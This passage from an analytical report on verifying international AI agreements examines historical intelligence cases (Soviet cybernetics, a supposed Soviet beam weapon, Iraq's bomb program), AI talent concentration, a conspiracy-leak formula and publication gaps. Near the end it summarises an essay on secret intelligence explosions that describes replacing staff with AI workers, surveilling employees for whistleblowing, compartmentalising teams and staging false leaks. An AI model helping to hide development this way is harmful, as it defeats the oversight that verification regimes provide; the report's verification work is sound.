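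Baltic Worlds compares the reports with the actual state of Soviet computing and automation. In 1964 CIA analysts wrote that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the center of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen in Moscow. The institute responsible for developing the idea was crammed into a few rooms and had no computer. In 1967 it received its first, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, went to see Soviet automation in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

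The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) lists six new institutes, which roughly doubled the total, as well as at least four new journals and six major conferences. It also mentions more than 100 computer centers that analysts had observed for the first time. The analysts inferred from this activity that the programs had accelerated markedly.

Some of the growth was only a change of name. The analysts themselves recorded that the institutes in Yerevan and Baku were reorganized computer centers. Soviet scientists also had a strong reason to relabel their work, because fields that Stalin's officials had suppressed could return under the protection of cybernetics. Genetics, for instance, became "biological cybernetics". The computer centers rarely had more than one machine each and were not connected to one another.

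(The 1966 report is more careful than its critics suggest. Its authors wrote that the national network was still at an early stage and that the best new Soviet computer would take years to become widely available. They also cited an American review of Soviet work on the logic of switching circuits, which found it behind American work overall but ahead on several particular problems. The reviewer got this result by reading the papers closely, and it is much more informative than the number of new journals.)

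An outside panel made a better assessment after Kennedy asked Wiesner in November 1962 to have experts compare the Soviet effort with the American one. The economist Kenneth Arrow, a panel member, thought Soviet mathematical planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing in operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions. He said the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of it. Arrow had a baseline that was missing from the earlier alarm, because he knew how much similar work went on in the United States without anyone calling it a national strategy.

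Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also took part, later called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He noted that the panel had been tempted to say it was true, because a genuine Soviet threat would have brought American AI research years of funding. Researchers face the same temptation whenever they are the only people able to judge a foreign program and would benefit from a domestic response to it.

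The Soviet researchers and their hopes were real. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* describes an Academy of Sciences program in the 1970s and 1980s that belonged to the same movement to make Soviet government more rational. But the analysts mistook enthusiasts' plans for state policy. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Ministry of Defense, which was building its own computer network, to let civilians use it too. The ministry answered that it got all the money it asked for, that the economists got nothing, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. The people promoting the national network in public were therefore a poor guide to where the money was going.

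### General Keegan's beam weapon

Published Soviet papers were part of the evidence cited for a Soviet "death beam". In May 1977 the trade journal Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon that would fire a beam of charged particles at incoming missiles. The claim came from Major General George Keegan, head of Air Force intelligence until that January, and a small team of physicists he had gathered. The report, *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977), lists their sources as satellites, published Soviet papers on high-energy physics, and visits between Soviet and Western physicists.

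Most of the controversy was about an unexplained site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. The CIA called it URDF-3, for "unidentified research and development facility". In September 1992 foreign visitors toured the site and learned that it had tested reactors for nuclear rockets, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and the hot gas provides the thrust. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, matches what Keegan's supporters saw with what had been there:

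| Observation | Keegan's interpretation | Actual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A building 200 feet wide and 700 feet long, with concrete walls 10 feet thick | It housed a particle accelerator and its power sources | Servicing three test reactors at once |
| Steel segments for spheres about 18 meters across, and chambers dug in granite | The spheres would capture energy from nuclear explosions | Underground tanks for liquid hydrogen |
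| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | The hydrogen helped pump out the tubes that the beam traveled through | Filling the underground tanks |
| Rings of precisely spaced sensors | They tracked the beam | Monitoring radiation from open-air tests |
| Large hydrogen flames | Beam tests were releasing gas | Testing the rocket reactors |

Evidence about people and papers came in only after the experts objected. A panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board studied the case for three days and rejected almost all of it, partly because its members saw no way to keep such a beam stable. Keegan's physicists then looked for a Soviet solution to each of the panel's objections, and within a few months they had decided that Soviet scientists had solved every problem. For storing the energy, they cited capacitors that used pressurized water, and for injecting the electrons, they cited a generator at an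 institute in Novosibirsk. When American scientists said that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous to use for cooling, the team pointed to Soviet papers on using it that way.

Soviet high-energy physics was such a large field that a search of its literature was likely to find something resembling each part of a weapon, whether or not anybody was building one. The matches Keegan found were therefore very weak evidence of a weapons program. His team could have checked this by running the same search on the United States. ITT and General Electric had invented the necessary gas-filled power lines years earlier, and a small American company had patented a suitable switch. A Soviet general using Keegan's method could have made much of the same case against the United States, even though the Pentagon had only exploratory projects at the time.

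The argument also required too many things to be true at once. Robinson counts seven areas of physics in which the Soviets would have had to succeed. If each success had been 90 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all seven would have been only 48 percent, or 21 percent if each had been 80 percent likely. Even seven successes would not have shown that anyone had put the parts together at Semipalatinsk. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the same point about Keegan's analysis, saying that one worst-case assumption may be right but a conclusion that depends on a whole group of them never is.

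According to an official whom Robinson quotes, the CIA's nuclear panel agreed that hundreds of Soviet laboratories and thousands of top scientists were developing technologies that a beam weapon would need, but it did not accept the Air Force's conclusions about the site. The panel's judgment seems right. The papers and visits were decent evidence of research that could have served a weapon, but most of that research could also have served fusion power, and nothing in it pointed to Semipalatinsk.

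Some of the personnel evidence pointed away from a Soviet beam weapon. In the summer of 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov toured American fusion laboratories and described his work on electron beams so openly that the US government classified much of what he had said. A government close to a weapon that could overturn the strategic balance would have had good reason to keep him at home, though Keegan's supporters took the episode as proof of a Soviet lead. An American physicist told Robinson that the two countries had few secrets from each other in this field, outside the laboratories that developed weapons. Fifteen years of such openness should have counted at least a little against the existence of a Soviet beam weapon.

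The skeptics were right, though some had a poor reason. The United States had tried to build a beam weapon under a project called Seesaw and given up after several years. One physicist complained that his older colleagues assumed the Russians couldn't do what Americans had failed to do. German physicists had assumed much the same about the American bomb.

The skeptics put forward about 20 explanations of the site, including a test stand for ramjet engines and a test site for commercial reactors, and the second was fairly close. But Pike finds no sign that anyone suggested the correct explanation, nuclear rockets. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket program before the Soviet tests began, and the Soviets had announced no such program. They also scheduled the tests for times when American imaging satellites were not overhead. Each odd observation looked like stronger evidence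 of a beam weapon than it was, because the analysts were comparing that explanation with a list that didn't include the true one.

The alarm had some basis. The site did hide a state program, though the analysts got its purpose wrong. One of the reactors was also used to test lasers powered by nuclear reactions, so the association with beam weapons was partly right. American intelligence reportedly observed more than half a dozen tests around 1976. This does not fit the dates the Soviets later gave, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

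President Carter, his defense secretary and the CIA all rejected the claim in 1977. It still increased political support for a large expansion of American research on beam weapons, which later contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program of the 1980s. The claim apparently misled some Russians too. Pike quotes an account of young scientists who were thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk in the 1980s because they had read Western reports and expected to work on "Keegan's beam". Their morale suffered when they found that it did not exist. An observer tracking talented Soviet graduates might have taken the arrival of some of them at the site as confirmation of the claim.

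### Iraqi engineers at a conference in Oregon

In August 1989 Iraqis attended the Ninth Conference on Detonation in Portland, Oregon. Iraq was working on an implosion bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a core of nuclear material from all sides at once, so the timing and shape of the detonation are critical. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later left the country, wrote that the conference "was targeted as a possible source of contacts, information and supplies". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* quotes him and attributes the operation to the ministry in charge of Iraq's military industry.

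The trip was part of a wider effort to learn from abroad. In Hamza's account, the trade attachés in Iraqi embassies usually worked for the ministry and helped it make contacts. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how Iraqi intelligence also used student networks to photocopy material in university libraries. Much of what Iraq wanted was freely available in libraries or large bookstores, though its agents sometimes bought the documents and secretly sent them home through front companies in Europe.

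By June 1990, ten months after Portland, Iraqi scientists had begun experiments on implosion. Outsiders learned the details only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Albright and Hibbs (1992) report that international inspectors found the program's archives in Baghdad on 22 September 1991, less than a week after Iraq's ambassador had told an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conference that his country had no nuclear weapons program.

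The Portland trip was probably only modest evidence of a bomb program when it happened. Iraq had just fought a long war with Iran, and its large conventional arms industry had its own reasons to be interested in explosives. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that Iraq would send people if it was designing a bomb and a 30 percent chance if it was not. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem unfair. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and an observer who had put the chance of a bomb program at 25 percent before the trip would have raised it to 40 percent.

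There were grounds for a higher starting estimate. In March 1989 *The World* (1989), a Los Angeles Times column, repeated a Washington Post story in which Israeli sources described a secret Iraqi crash program to build nuclear warheads. The sources said Iraq hoped to test one within two years and was using enriched uranium left over from the Osirak reactor, which Israel had bombed in 1981. They were right that a program existed but seem to have been wrong, or early, about the uranium, because Iraq planned to divert material under international inspection but never did. An observer who took the story seriously and started at, say, 60 percent would have reached 75 percent after Portland.

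Inspections missed Iraq's program even though newspapers had reported suspicions of one and part of the secret work went on in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain why the last steps toward a bomb are hard to detect. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large plants or produces detectable emissions, but a state can design and assemble a weapon in small laboratories. A few engineers asking questions about explosives may be among the only outward signs of that work.

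A secret program can reduce or increase its researchers' visible activity, depending on how advanced it is. The American physicists of 1940 led their field and had results to hide, so they stopped publishing them. Iraq was far behind and needed to learn, so its people traveled, read and asked questions. An observer who looks only for people and papers that disappear will miss a program that is still catching up.

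Even after the archives were found, experts disagreed about how advanced the program had been. Bomb designers who studied the captured documents reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working weapon by at least three years. The Federation of American Scientists adds that several experts familiar with the inspections thought it possible in 6 to 24 months if Iraq had seized its foreign-supplied uranium and rushed to build one device. If experts with the program's own papers could disagree this much, an outsider watching conferences could not have judged how close Iraq was.

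### Scientific literature as a screening tool at the IAEA

After Iraq, states pushed the IAEA to look for secret facilities as well as checking declared ones. It collects scientific literature to help with that search. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the agency's sources of leads on undeclared sites under the basic inspection agreements as tips from third parties, states' own declarations, satellite images and other open information. Such evidence is typically only suggestive, because a tip may be false and a scientific paper may have an innocent explanation.

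Weak evidence can still be useful if a stronger check follows it. Baker compares this to pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory tests many people cheaply and then retests the few who might be ill. Reading papers suits the first stage because it takes few resources and covers many institutes, and visits by inspectors suit the second. About 130 countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes such visits much easier and requires countries to report some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. A paper describing such research at an institute the state had not listed would give the agency a specific question to ask.

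A government's answers about a clue can be more revealing than the clue itself, because it seems hard to invent a cover story that fits every record. Syria told the agency that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid. Iran said that nothing had happened at a suspected site during a certain period, but commercial satellite pictures contradicted this.

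Literature monitoring can catch only what a state lets its scientists publish, and a state with a secret program can usually stop incriminating papers from appearing. A gap in the literature is harder to act on than a paper. Under the basic safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is widely expected to have credible evidence of a violation before it demands a special inspection, and a professor's failure to publish would hardly qualify. A confirmed lead may also be minor. The Additional Protocol helped the IAEA find undeclared past experiments in South Korea and Egypt, but these were small research activities and not part of a state's attempt to build a bomb.

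The work is also slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force had any undeclared nuclear activity, compared with 62 of 131 for 2019, the year before the pandemic.

### Who found the undeclared nuclear programs

Baker also reviewed how well nuclear verification has worked. He cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspectors working under the basic agreements missed the secret facilities of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as Yugoslavia's research and South Korea's purchases abroad. Of the seven states, only North Korea built a weapon, after announcing that it had left the treaty.

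The agency investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. Its routine procedures never led it to the facilities first, although its early inspections in North Korea did reveal that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

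Three out of four is the share of investigations that intelligence started, so it isn't a detection rate. It does not measure how many facilities the intelligence agencies missed, or how long they took to find the others. The tip about Syria's reactor reached the IAEA after Israel had bombed the site. In Iran's case, people still dispute whether American intelligence or a dissident group revealed the first two sites. Before 1991, the negotiators of the basic agreements had reportedly counted on intelligence agencies to find secret plants, but Iraq showed that the agencies could not always do so.

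The record contains even less about researchers' behavior. Intelligence agencies publish little about their methods, and the available reports mention spies, nuclear trade, satellite pictures and open sources without showing what each contributed. A missing physicist or an odd paper may have first drawn attention to one of these sites. Or such clues may never have mattered much, and analysts may have looked at people only after satellite pictures or a spy had revealed a site.

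The stronger inspections under the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure since the late 1990s, but this is weak evidence that they work, because there have been hardly any known tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while under such a protocol, and there the agency did discover undeclared activities, again at least partly through tips.

### Cases missing from the record

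All of these counts leave out programs that nobody found. Suppose outsiders detected seven of the ten known secret programs in time and learned of the other three only later. The detection rate would seem to be 70 percent. If there were another five undiscovered programs, the true rate would be 7 in 15, or 47 percent, but researchers could not tell this from the record.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. First, states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both work better if others know about the weapons. Second, when governments or their interests change, they may disclose programs that were previously hidden, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. The first reason applies best to programs that succeeded. A state that gave up halfway has little to gain prestige from, and even among the ten states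 widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. The first reason would also be weaker for AI, since a state could use a secret system for research or espionage without revealing it.

False alarms are missing from the record for a different reason. An analyst who suspects a laboratory, checks, and finds nothing usually leaves at most a classified file. Keegan's mistake is famous because he went public after he retired and the Soviet Union then collapsed, which let visitors see the site fifteen years later. The cybernetics scare is known from presidential papers, memoirs and secret reports; the CIA did not release its 1964 study of Soviet AI until 2018. Both false alarms became matters of national policy. An observer would most need to count the ordinary ones, which wasted a month of somebody's time, but these are almost never on record.

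These gaps affect both halves of a likelihood ratio. We would need a fair sample of secret programs to estimate how often their scientists fall silent, but programs whose scientists visibly fell silent were more likely to be discovered. The wartime uranium work is remembered partly because Flerov noticed the silence. Estimating how often scientists fall silent when there is no program would require records of unremarkable silences, which nobody had a reason to keep. The first gap probably makes silence look more common in secret programs than it is, and the second makes it look rarer in ordinary life. Both errors raise the ratio, so someone who took ratios straight from the famous cases would be too quick to believe in a secret program.

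## How many people a frontier AI project needs and where they work now

Far more people work on AI today than worked on fission when Flerov noticed the missing papers. A secret program might take a few hundred of them without outsiders noticing, unless they were people the whole field would miss. Whether outsiders would notice depends on how many people the work requires and how many others could do it.

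### The size of the pool

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate starts from the 2,708 people whom six companies credited for their models. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. The three Chinese companies named fewer, with 199 at DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3, 177 at Alibaba for Qwen3 and 168 at Moonshot for Kimi K2. Nearly half of the estimate is a guess to cover Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies that may have capable staff.

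The number of people essential to frontier development is smaller and even less certain. The same paper puts it in the hundreds. It cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. That is one executive's opinion, but he was well placed to judge.

Many more people know something about AI. About 70,000 attend the top conferences, the relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field.

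A secret project of 300 people would take 6 percent of the 5,000 but only 0.4 percent of the conference-goers. If it needed 50 of the people Luan had in mind, it would take at least a third of them. Their absence would not show up in overall conference attendance. Someone watching the right 150 people could hardly miss it, but it is difficult to know who those people are.

### What contributor lists show

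Model reports also give a rough idea of how many people one project needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the names in the reports on GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini models. The table adds the treaty drafters' 2024 and 2025 counts and figures from three newer reports, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Year | People credited | Narrower group |
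|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 287, without Microsoft's staff | 85 core contributors |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 529 | 222 core contributors |
| Gemini | 2024 | 1,254 | 712 core contributors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 199 | |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 177 | |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 168 | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 470 | |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | more than 3,000 | |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | 318 | 270 in research and engineering |
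| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | about 590 | 465 in research and engineering |

The companies count contributors differently. Meta's rule is unusually clear. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) defines a contributor as someone who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration, and a core contributor as someone who worked on it for at least two-thirds. Google's figure of more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 includes operations staff. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) include lawyers, communications staff and the people who handled contracts and pricing, few of whom a secret project would need. Counts of the same paper can also differ. The draft treaty gives 559 names for Llama 3, while the other count gives 529.

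The lists also probably omit the workers who build and maintain data centers and the employees of suppliers. OpenAI's report, for example, thanks Microsoft's cloud division without naming its staff. A contributor list is therefore a poor guide to how many people know that a project exists, but a better one to how many researchers and engineers a state would have to find. The Chinese lists suggest that fewer than 200 can be enough for a strong model, though those teams could draw on published research and widely available software. A secret project might have to do some of that work itself if other laboratories stopped publishing, so three hundred seems a reasonable guess for a small but serious effort.

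DeepSeek's two 2026 reports both list their contributors and mark those who have left, so they can be used to measure staff turnover, which is more useful than size. The June report lists 260 people in research and engineering who were still with the company. Three months later, the second report marked seven of them as departed, listed another six under business and compliance, and left out about a dozen more without explanation.

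Most of the dozen probably have ordinary explanations. The two reports cover different models, so some people may not have worked on the second. The June list gives a few of the missing people only by surname and initials, and the September list may include them under their full names. But an outsider who compared the lists by computer would find about twelve unexplained disappearances in one quarter, nearly 5 percent of the June staff, at a fast-growing company. This is one comparison at one company, but it gives a first idea of the baseline.

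If a secret project took 300 people evenly from the 5,000, each company would lose 6 percent of its technical staff, or about 16 of DeepSeek's 260. A normal quarter already has a dozen unexplained absences, so 16 more would be noticeable but would not prove much. If the project took 100 people from DeepSeek alone, nobody comparing the lists could miss their absence.

### How concentrated the talent is

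A state cannot easily recruit evenly from the whole world. It draws mainly on people who live in the country or would move there, so the relevant pool is smaller than 5,000. Of the 2,708 people in the draft treaty's count, the three American companies credited 2,164, or 80 percent, and the three Chinese companies 544. A project of 300 would have taken more than half of the people on the Chinese lists. (The split describes employers, not places of work or nationalities. It also exaggerates the American share to the extent that Google credits people whom DeepSeek would leave off. DeepSeek's own list has grown so much since then that the Chinese total is out of date.)

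Claims about where the "top" researchers work depend on how one defines "top". Contributor lists name the people who worked on a model but usually do not rank them. Academic studies tend to rank people by citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAlex, a large open database of scientific papers, and found that leading AI researchers had moved from universities to industry in large numbers over the past decade, particularly to the major technology firms. Citations work reasonably well for academics but badly for an engineer who has spent five years keeping large training runs from failing at a company that publishes little, even though she might be more useful to a secret project than a famous professor. Counting authors at leading conferences has the same weakness.

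The move to industry also creates false positives. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites the same study's estimate that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Their disappearance from a university looks the most suspicious because a secret program might well want them, but they are far more likely to have joined a technology company. A drop in the quality of their papers would add little evidence of secret work, because Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry.

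Pay is one reason for the concentration. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A government would struggle to match that, and secrecy would raise the salaries it had to offer. Schneier and Sanders mention studies which found that industry research jobs attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower if they allow publication, so an employer that forbids it has to pay about a quarter more. A state might make up the difference with access to computers, an appeal to patriotism or compulsion.

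This concentration helps observers because a few companies employ most of the people worth watching, and six of those companies have already published more than 2,700 names. It equally helps a state that would rather secretly take charge of a company than build a new laboratory, because the team it needs already works there and an observer counting staff would see no change.

### The chance that somebody talks

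The number of people also affects how long a secret can last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for this in order to test claims such as that the moon landings were faked:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the time in years, and p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, and if people act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The expression in square brackets is therefore the probability that at least one person exposes the secret in a year. Grimes treats that as the average number of exposures per year. If exposures occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of having none in t years is exp(−t × rate), and L, the chance of at least one, is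 1 minus that.

Grimes's preferred value of p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million. For an AI project of 300 people, this gives a yearly rate of exposure of about 0.12 percent and a five-year chance of 0.6 percent, so the project would probably stay secret almost indefinitely. For 125,000 people, roughly the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak, the yearly rate is 40 percent and the five-year chance is 86 percent.

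The formula has a small flaw that matters only for very large groups. It treats a probability, which cannot exceed 1, as a rate, which can, so even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, it would give only a 63 percent chance of a leak within a year. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent each year gives a leak probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), which is still 0.6 percent for the 300 people but 92 percent for the 125,000.

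Grimes himself found a more serious error. The original paper also covered groups whose size changes, and for them it multiplied the current yearly rate by the whole time elapsed. For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell as they died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. *Correction* (Grimes 2016), published five weeks later, replaced the product with an integral, which adds up the rate over time. The formula for a constant number of people did not change, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) used it again with the same value of p. The correction makes little practical difference for a small AI project that grows. The rate is almost proportional to the head count, so a project that grows steadily from 100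 to 500 people over five years runs about the same risk as one that has 300 throughout.

### Why the leak rate is unreliable

The weak point is p, which Grimes estimated from three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved the formula for p.

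| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Resulting p per person per year | Five-year chance of exposure for 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 percent |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 percent |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 percent |

For the same 300 people, the estimated chance of exposure is thus either negligible or close to one in three, depending on which scandal's leak rate is used. The close agreement between the first two cases offers only limited reassurance because their head counts are so rough. Grimes used the entire staff of the National Security Agency for PRISM and a modern figure for all the Public Health Service's officers for Tuskegee. He knew both figures were far too high and chose them to make secrets look easier to keep. If only 300 people at the agency had known about PRISM,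 p would be 100 times larger, and another secret shared by 300 people would have a 44 percent chance of coming out within five years.

Using whole institutions biases the estimate of p downward. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that leaving out secrets nobody has revealed biases it upward. Grimes's figure would be a lower bound, as he calls it, only if those secrets were as likely to leak as the three he chose, and their absence from the record suggests they were not. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the true rate for a secret laboratory could be higher or lower than four in a million.

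Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so most of it was hardly secret. Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM, and it is hard to say how often another person would do the same. In all three cases the person who spoke out had come across the wrongdoing at work and had not taken part in it. This suggests that N should include everyone in a position to find out, a number Hagen thinks may be impossible to measure.

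Grimes's model covers only leaks from inside and explicitly excludes discovery by outsiders. Peierls needed no leak to judge the scale of German nuclear research, so a low value of L does not mean that a program is safe from detection. An AI program also may not need to stay secret for long. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies achieve their aims before they come to light. If an AI project needed only one year, the chance of exposure after five years would be irrelevant.

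The formula still correctly implies that, other things being equal, fewer people means fewer leaks. For small groups, the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of people. A state therefore has a reason to want a smaller staff, which AI itself may make possible.

### Automation and the size of the staff

So far, better AI has not made the contributor lists shorter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 74 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 54 percent for its predecessor. Over the same three months, the number of researchers and engineers listed in DeepSeek's reports rose by 72 percent. One company's hiring cannot show whether AI reduces the number of people a project needs, since a growing firm may use automation to do more work with more people. A secret project could instead use it to do the same work with fewer.

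*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI workforce could keep secrets better than a human one. Its example is an imagined researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave the site for years, takes frequent polygraph tests and works under constant surveillance. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they would cost little with AI systems. An AI system cannot leave its workplace, and its operators can record everything it reads and writes and erase its memory.

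The essay then describes how a company might replace most of the staff who improve its models, especially junior staff, and put a very small team of scientists in charge of thousands of AI workers. The company could use other AI systems to monitor employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. It could also divide the staff into teams that know little about one another, with AI assistants passing on only the information each person needs. The displaced researchers would move to unrelated teams within the company, because a sudden wave of departures might attract attention.

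That last step matters most for anyone watching researchers, because if the displaced staff stay with their employer and keep their public profiles, the usual signs of a team forming never appear. By Grimes's formula, cutting the number of people who know the secret from 300 to 30 reduces the five-year chance of a leak from 0.6 percent to 0.06 percent, or from 30 percent to under 4 percent with the FBI figure. The real reduction could be larger, because a project can choose and watch 30 people more carefully than 300.

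The essay considers several objections and concludes that a secret project of this kind is somewhat unlikely but plausible. A company might need customers to help improve its models, and it would probably need investors. The essay guesses the cost at $10 billion to $100 billion, which is hard to raise for a secret product, though a government would have less trouble. Foreign intelligence agencies might find out, and the data centers would be hard to hide. On the last point, the essay replies that companies are already building enormous data centers in public, and that from outside, a data center full of AI researchers looks much like one that serves ordinary customers.

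It also questions Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. An employee who announced that the company's AI was now speeding up research dramatically might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. A commenter on the essay suggests that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the system working on its own or a large volume of internal correspondence. Another suggests that a company could stage false leaks until people stopped listening.

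*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that automation could weaken evidence from personnel, but expects that some people will still be needed to lead the organization, to build and repair the data centers, and possibly to oversee what the AI systems do. It also suggests requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation and could report it themselves.

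This reply is stronger for leaks than for signs in researchers' behavior. A technician who replaces failed chips can talk to a journalist or an inspector, though she may not know what the chips are computing. But she has no publications or conference talks to stop, so an observer who relies on papers and profiles would learn little from her.

If automation removes junior staff first, the leaders who remain will be the people whose judgment is hardest to replace, and they are likely to be among the best known in the field. Thirty of them would be at least a fifth of the group that Luan described. If a state moved them to a new site, their absence would be conspicuous despite their small number, but a state could avoid this by leaving them in their present jobs.

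## Drops in publication

A state that leaves its recruits in their present jobs still has to decide what they may publish. If it holds back their papers, an observer may see one author stop publishing, a whole group publish less, or a topic disappear while its researchers keep publishing on other subjects. A topic's disappearance is usually the strongest evidence of the three, because most innocent reasons to stop publishing would have stopped the authors' other papers too.

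### Authors, groups and topics

A gap in one author's publications is the easiest kind to find and explain. The author may be ill, have joined a company, or be two years into a hard problem. Counting a whole group's papers together reduces the effect of these individual circumstances, but not of causes that affect everyone at once, such as lost funding or an employer's new rules.

When a topic disappears but its authors keep publishing, their other papers serve as a comparison. The authors are evidently healthy, employed and free to publish something, and the database still records them. Flerov based his 1942 inference on this kind of silence. Suppose a group publishes 30 papers a year, a fifth of them on one topic, and then publishes 30 papers in a year with none on that topic. If each new paper had an independent one-in-five chance of being on the topic, the probability of this would be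 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. The real probability is higher because one project can produce several papers. If all six of the earlier papers came from one project, the group may have stopped publishing on the topic because the project ended.

Employers also move researchers from one topic to another. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. If these researchers now write about something else, their publication records will show a drop in work on protein structure, even though nobody has forbidden them to publish on it.

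Changes in research fashion are harder to allow for. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyzed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. At the language-processing conference ACL, neural machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models multiplied. An observer can compare a group's publications with those of everyone else who worked on the same topic. If one country's researchers have dropped a topic that is still growing elsewhere, fashion is a poor explanation. The comparison fails when everyone stops publishing at once, as American physicists did in 1940. The observer then has to judge whether the topic should still be attracting papers.

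That judgment is difficult in AI. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. They set four warning criteria using data up to 2021 and tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The criteria identified 63 percent of the surges, but only 27 percent of the topics they flagged surged, compared with 13.5 percent of all topics. Because most flagged topics did not surge, a promising topic's failure to grow is not evidence that someone is suppressing it.

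The table sets out how often each innocent cause is likely to produce each kind of silence. The entries are rough judgments.

| Innocent cause | One author stops | A group publishes less | A topic vanishes, its authors carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Often | Sometimes | Rarely, if the topic was large |
| Illness, promotion or a new job | Often | Only if it affects several people | Hardly ever |
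| Missing database records | Often | Often | Only if the removals target the topic |
| Fashion or reassignment | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Commercial secrecy | Often | Often | Often |

### Measuring a silence

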